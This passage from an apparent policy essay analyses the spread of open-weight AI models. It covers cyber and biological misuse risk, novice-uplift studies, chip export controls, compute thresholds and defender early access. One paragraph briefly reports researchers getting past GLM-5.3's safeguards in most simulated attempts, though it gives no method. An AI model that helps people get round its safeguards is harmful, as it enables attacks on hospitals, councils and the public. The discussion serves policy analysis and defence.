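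A better model is little help to defenders who can't act on what it finds. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run on their own. This is compatible with Mozilla's optimism about the longer run. But Mozilla has a skilled security team and can send an update to every user, so it is not representative of a small hospital or a town council.

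Safeguards do little to change this for open models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections in 64–100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result. But no provider of GLM-5.3 blocked Ament and colleagues at any point in their experiment, although they had described the work as a security exercise. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws but far too short to replace old equipment.

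The leading edge also keeps moving. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with that ability would be available to download between April and July 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but organisations that take a year to install updates would have to start now.

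Older AI therefore seems more likely to become harmless to well-maintained software than to stay dangerous, after what may be a rough year or two. If nobody updates a system, an old model remains as dangerous to it as on the day the model was released. The NCSC found that good practice would have stopped nearly every attack, which supports both conclusions because the defence existed but the victims had not put it in place.

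### Biological misuse

Defences against disease are much slower to deploy than software fixes, which can reach millions of computers in a day. A new vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and be given to people one dose at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised within a year of the virus's discovery, by far the fastest vaccine development in history, and much of the world waited longer for doses. If an old AI model could help someone cause an outbreak, defenders with a better model might respond faster but still fail to prevent the harm.

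Much therefore depends on whether AI gives that kind of help to people who lack the skills. Two studies from early 2026 support different answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks related to work with viruses. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling these results gave a success rate about 1.4 times as high with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered participants slightly or helped them substantially.

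*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took many hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken without AI, novices with AI outscored the experts. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

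The physical work probably explains the difference between the two results. AI can supply knowledge that a beginner lacks, but it can't yet supply manual skill or notice what went wrong at the bench. The Nth Country Experiment had a similar limit, since its three physicists designed a bomb on paper without having to make any of it.

Neither study measured how much open-weight models add. The laboratory trial used closed models, but its results now apply roughly to open ones too. An open model had passed OpenAI's o3 by January 2026, so for most of the year people have been able to download a model about as capable in general as those in the trial. The trial suggests that models at this level help beginners only modestly in the laboratory. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the much stronger models of late 2026, which will themselves be old in a year.

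Safeguards are also weaker. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. This doesn't show whether its answers would help anyone. But if a later open model does give serious help, its developer can't withdraw the copies or add safeguards that users can't remove.

Some defences would work whether an attacker used an old model or a new one. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine reduce the harm from many diseases, whether natural or deliberately spread. Governments would have to pay for most of this years in advance, without knowing whether an attack would ever come. Until they do, biological misuse of AI is more like the 1945 bomb than hacking is, because a defender's lead in AI protects people only after a long delay. But nobody doubts what the bomb can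 do, whereas the best laboratory evidence so far shows that old AI models have a small and uncertain effect.

### The benefits of old models

An old model also stays useful, as an old drug does. A model that translates medical leaflets accurately will still do so after better models appear, and most people who need a leaflet translated won't care which model ranks highest.

Open-weight models have some advantages over newer closed ones. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire it. Researchers can examine and alter its inner workings. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications whose methods required access to a model's weights. Some of that work is on safety, including part of AISI's own research.

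Defenders benefit too. A small software company that cannot get early access to the strongest closed models can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own code, at the same price an attacker would pay. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this use despite their criticism of Z.ai, and Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The company also has an advantage over the attacker because it can search its code before publishing it.

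## What has been proposed for AI on the strength of these cases, 2023–2026

Most proposals for controlling AI resemble measures governments have already tried with bombs, computers or medicines. Limits on computing power came first and follow the old export rules for supercomputers quite closely. Some later proposals drew on nuclear controls, while others were based on the assumption that AI would spread and set out ways to prepare for it.

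In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguished policies with a *frontier target*, which are aimed at the best models of the time, from those with a *fixed-capability target*, which are aimed at one level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner hack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach while a fixed level gets cheaper, so a rule that works for the first may be useless for the second.

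### Limits on computing

| Limit | What officials measure | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Computer exports, 1991–2002 | Peak speed | Each computer |
| Training thresholds, from 2023 | Total operations | Each model |
| Chip exports to China, January 2026 | Peak speed and memory speed | Each chip, with a cap on numbers |
| Remote access for Chinese companies, November 2026 | Combined peak speed | All the chips in linked data centres |

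In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

The old computer limits had to rise because ordinary machines kept getting faster, but a training threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the American threshold of October 2023 would have had to drop to about 4 × 10^24 operations by October 2026, or to about 5 × 10^23 if the compute needed falls sixfold a year. Each cut would extend the threshold to smaller developers, so regulators would have more developers to watch.

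Training compute thresholds work only as long as new capabilities appear first in very large runs. Thresholds aimed at frontier models seemed safer while the leading developers' training runs kept growing. But a regulator who watched only runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so 10^26 may already be too high.

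### American chip controls up to December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the scope of the restrictions several times. The most ambitious version was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It would have required licences for chips in most of the world and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

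In January 2026 the administration relaxed the limit for China. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for chips like Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they decide case by case. The rule rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, which is under the new policy's threshold of 21,000. The policy also limits memory speed, which the old Mtops measure ignored.

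A company may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to US customers, and an independent laboratory has to test samples of each shipment. In the 1990s, officials raised the computer limits mainly because buyers could get the machines anyway. The January change was more of a choice, and the Bureau justified it by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI.

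Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. The Bureau tried to close this gap in November with a rule described in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

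Under the November rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H200s) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule adds up the chips in all linked data centres, so it avoids the basic flaw of the 1990s limits, which let buyers connect any number of permitted computers. A customer could presumably still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though using them together for one training run might make the data centres "linked". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

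How long the limit of 750 chips would matter depends on the capability it is meant to restrict. Running at 40% of their peak speed for three months, 750 chips could do about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 42 to come within that limit. That would take 3.4 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 2.1 years if it falls sixfold.

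The test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computer limits gives a similar answer. A limit is workable only between U, the speed that the government can no longer control, and N, the lowest speed that an important use needs. They estimated that U rose about 1.35-fold a year in the mid-1990s, while N stayed constant. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in 15 years. For a fixed AI capability, N also falls. If U rises 1.4-fold and N falls threefold each year, the same gap closes in a little over three years.

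Chip limits still have some effect. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several published improvements on small language models. Those that help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times more efficient, so a developer with few chips can keep improving its models. Others made the small models worse but became more useful as the models grew. Chip limits should hold back this second group most, and Sanderson and colleagues think it includes many of the biggest advances, such as the transformer.

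They also point out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, on weaker chips, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because that Llama model was unusually inefficient. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the company's problem and that money never had been.

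Congress may soon tighten the limits again. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of such bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders planned to attach three of them to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but they had not yet become law.

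The compute needed for a fixed capability falls about fivefold in 18 months if it falls threefold a year, and about 15-fold if it falls sixfold a year. The ban would therefore do little to keep today's capabilities out of China. It could do more to limit how many frontier models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but only until Chinese manufacturers can make enough good chips.

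### Treating chips like uranium

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a non-proliferation regime for AI. They likened advanced chips to fissile material, which governments count, guard and track. As Toner describes the plan, governments would track chips to restrict their spread, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks. The aim was to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treated rivalry between great powers separately, and expected the threat of sabotage to restrain it.

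The comparison with nuclear weapons is fairly good for controls that target frontier AI. A cluster of several hundred thousand chips is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on a few suppliers, rather like an enrichment plant. Toner thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of organisations able to build such a cluster, but she calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

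AI chips also have many more civilian buyers than enriched uranium does. A room full of them might belong to a bank, a hospital or a film studio, so it is not suspicious in itself, as an uninspected enrichment plant is. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, which the officials who visited exported supercomputers in the 1990s could not do for those machines.

Model weights are harder still to control. Stealing uranium depletes the owner's stock and yields a fixed amount, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original intact and can make many more copies. Better security at the leading companies would reduce the risk of theft, but it would not affect models that developers publish on purpose. By May 2026 at least eight organisations had matched the best released model of a year earlier. A non-proliferation regime would need all of them, including those in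 China, to keep such models closed.

The falling cost of a fixed capability is the hardest objection to answer. Toner asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the level of enrichment required, fell every year. At first governments could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

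The compute needed for a fixed AI capability may fall sixfold a year. If the cost of the cheapest route to a bomb, about $200 million in 1993, had fallen at that rate, it would have been about $26,000 five years later. In fact that cost had hardly changed for a quarter of a century, which gave the nuclear treaties time to work.

The proposal also copies only part of nuclear control. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, often because they had allies and trade to lose. Terrorist groups have no allies or trade to lose, so a regime aimed at them has to rely almost entirely on restricting supply.

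Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, add that such a regime would keep growing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that non-proliferation gains a government a few months at most while good open-weight models are available. To gain more time, it would have to license models and restrict what researchers publish. They compare this with American controls on encryption software, which the government gave up after court rulings and protests.

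Some supporters of tight control accept that controlling chips is not enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how an international agreement might also cover models, algorithms and data. For example, countries might agree to limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and to require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The paper concedes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Controlling algorithms also means keeping methods secret, even though researchers can carry them in their heads. Secrecy did much less to contain the bomb than the difficulty of making fissile material did.

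### Preparing for the spread

Others had already suggested putting more effort into living with widespread AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who has a capability gets less practical as more companies develop AI, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They present adaptation as a complement to such controls.

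Adaptation still needs some delay before others catch up. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this delay a "critical period" and want leading developers to use it to warn governments and help build defences. Toner calls much the same interval an *adaptation buffer*. She would use it to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery after an attack.

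Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases so that it ends later, and better forecasts can make it begin earlier. If the open-weight lag in hacking is five months and a forecast gives a year's warning, defenders have 17 months. The extra year is most useful for slow work such as replacing old hospital equipment or building vaccine factories. It is less useful for fixing software flaws, because nobody can fix a flaw before finding it.

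Toner expected that a capability would often take a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a good home computer. People trying to prepare now seem likely to have less time than that, since small models have matched frontier models within a year and larger open models catch up at hacking in four to seven months.

Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their best example in the newer essay is software that automatically finds flaws in other programs, for instance by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was not painless, and that teenagers could once take down major websites.

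They also explain why governments might prefer restrictions. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local governments, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. The NCSC's finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw in autumn 2026 partly supports their case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual. These systems could respond faster than people, but somebody would still have to install them in the neglected places.

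Preparation may not be enough to prevent some harms. Heim and Pilz think this may be true of biotechnology, and they want governments to be ready to restrict access to compute if a capability heavily favours attackers. Toner concedes that AI could advance so quickly that several threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare.

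Kapoor and Narayanan address the worry about biological attacks with controls outside the AI model. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials however the attacker got the idea. In a sense, this follows nuclear control more closely than chip limits do, because it restricts the physical things an attack requires. The controls would have to last as long as an attack still needed those things, which could be decades, though cheaper laboratory equipment might shorten that.

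### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately tried to create a buffer by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Early access helped the defenders find thousands of flaws, but it could not make the owners of affected computers install the fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient on its own, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help.

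Z.ai did the same on a smaller scale, giving security partners a two-week preview of GLM-5.3. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, the defenders' head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai published the weights in August. That is long enough for a browser maker to release fixes, but too short for a hospital that installs updates once a year.

This arrangement looks a little like a new drug's period of exclusivity, but nobody can rely on how long it will last. Generic companies can plan around the dates on which a drug's patents and data exclusivity end, whereas an AI developer's exclusivity in practice lasts until the first competitor releases a rival model. Anthropic could decide when to sell Mythos Preview more widely, but it could not control when Z.ai would publish a rival.

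Drug-style protection would not solve this. A patent stops rivals from copying a molecule but not from inventing a different drug for the same disease, and Z.ai trained its own model without needing a copy of Anthropic's. The incentives also differ. Exclusivity lets a drug company charge more, so the company wants it to last, whereas an AI developer that limits access gives up sales to protect other people's computers. The developer will probably find limiting access harder to justify once a competitor sells something similar.

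A government could set the date of each release by requiring a licence. Critics writing in Lawfare doubt that a process with unknown standards and disputed legal authority would reliably make anyone safer. They also note that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use only internally, which a rule about releases would miss. An American licence would not bind Z.ai, so China would have had to enforce the same date to keep a capability like that of GLM-5.3 out of general circulation for the 15 months that a slow hospital might need.
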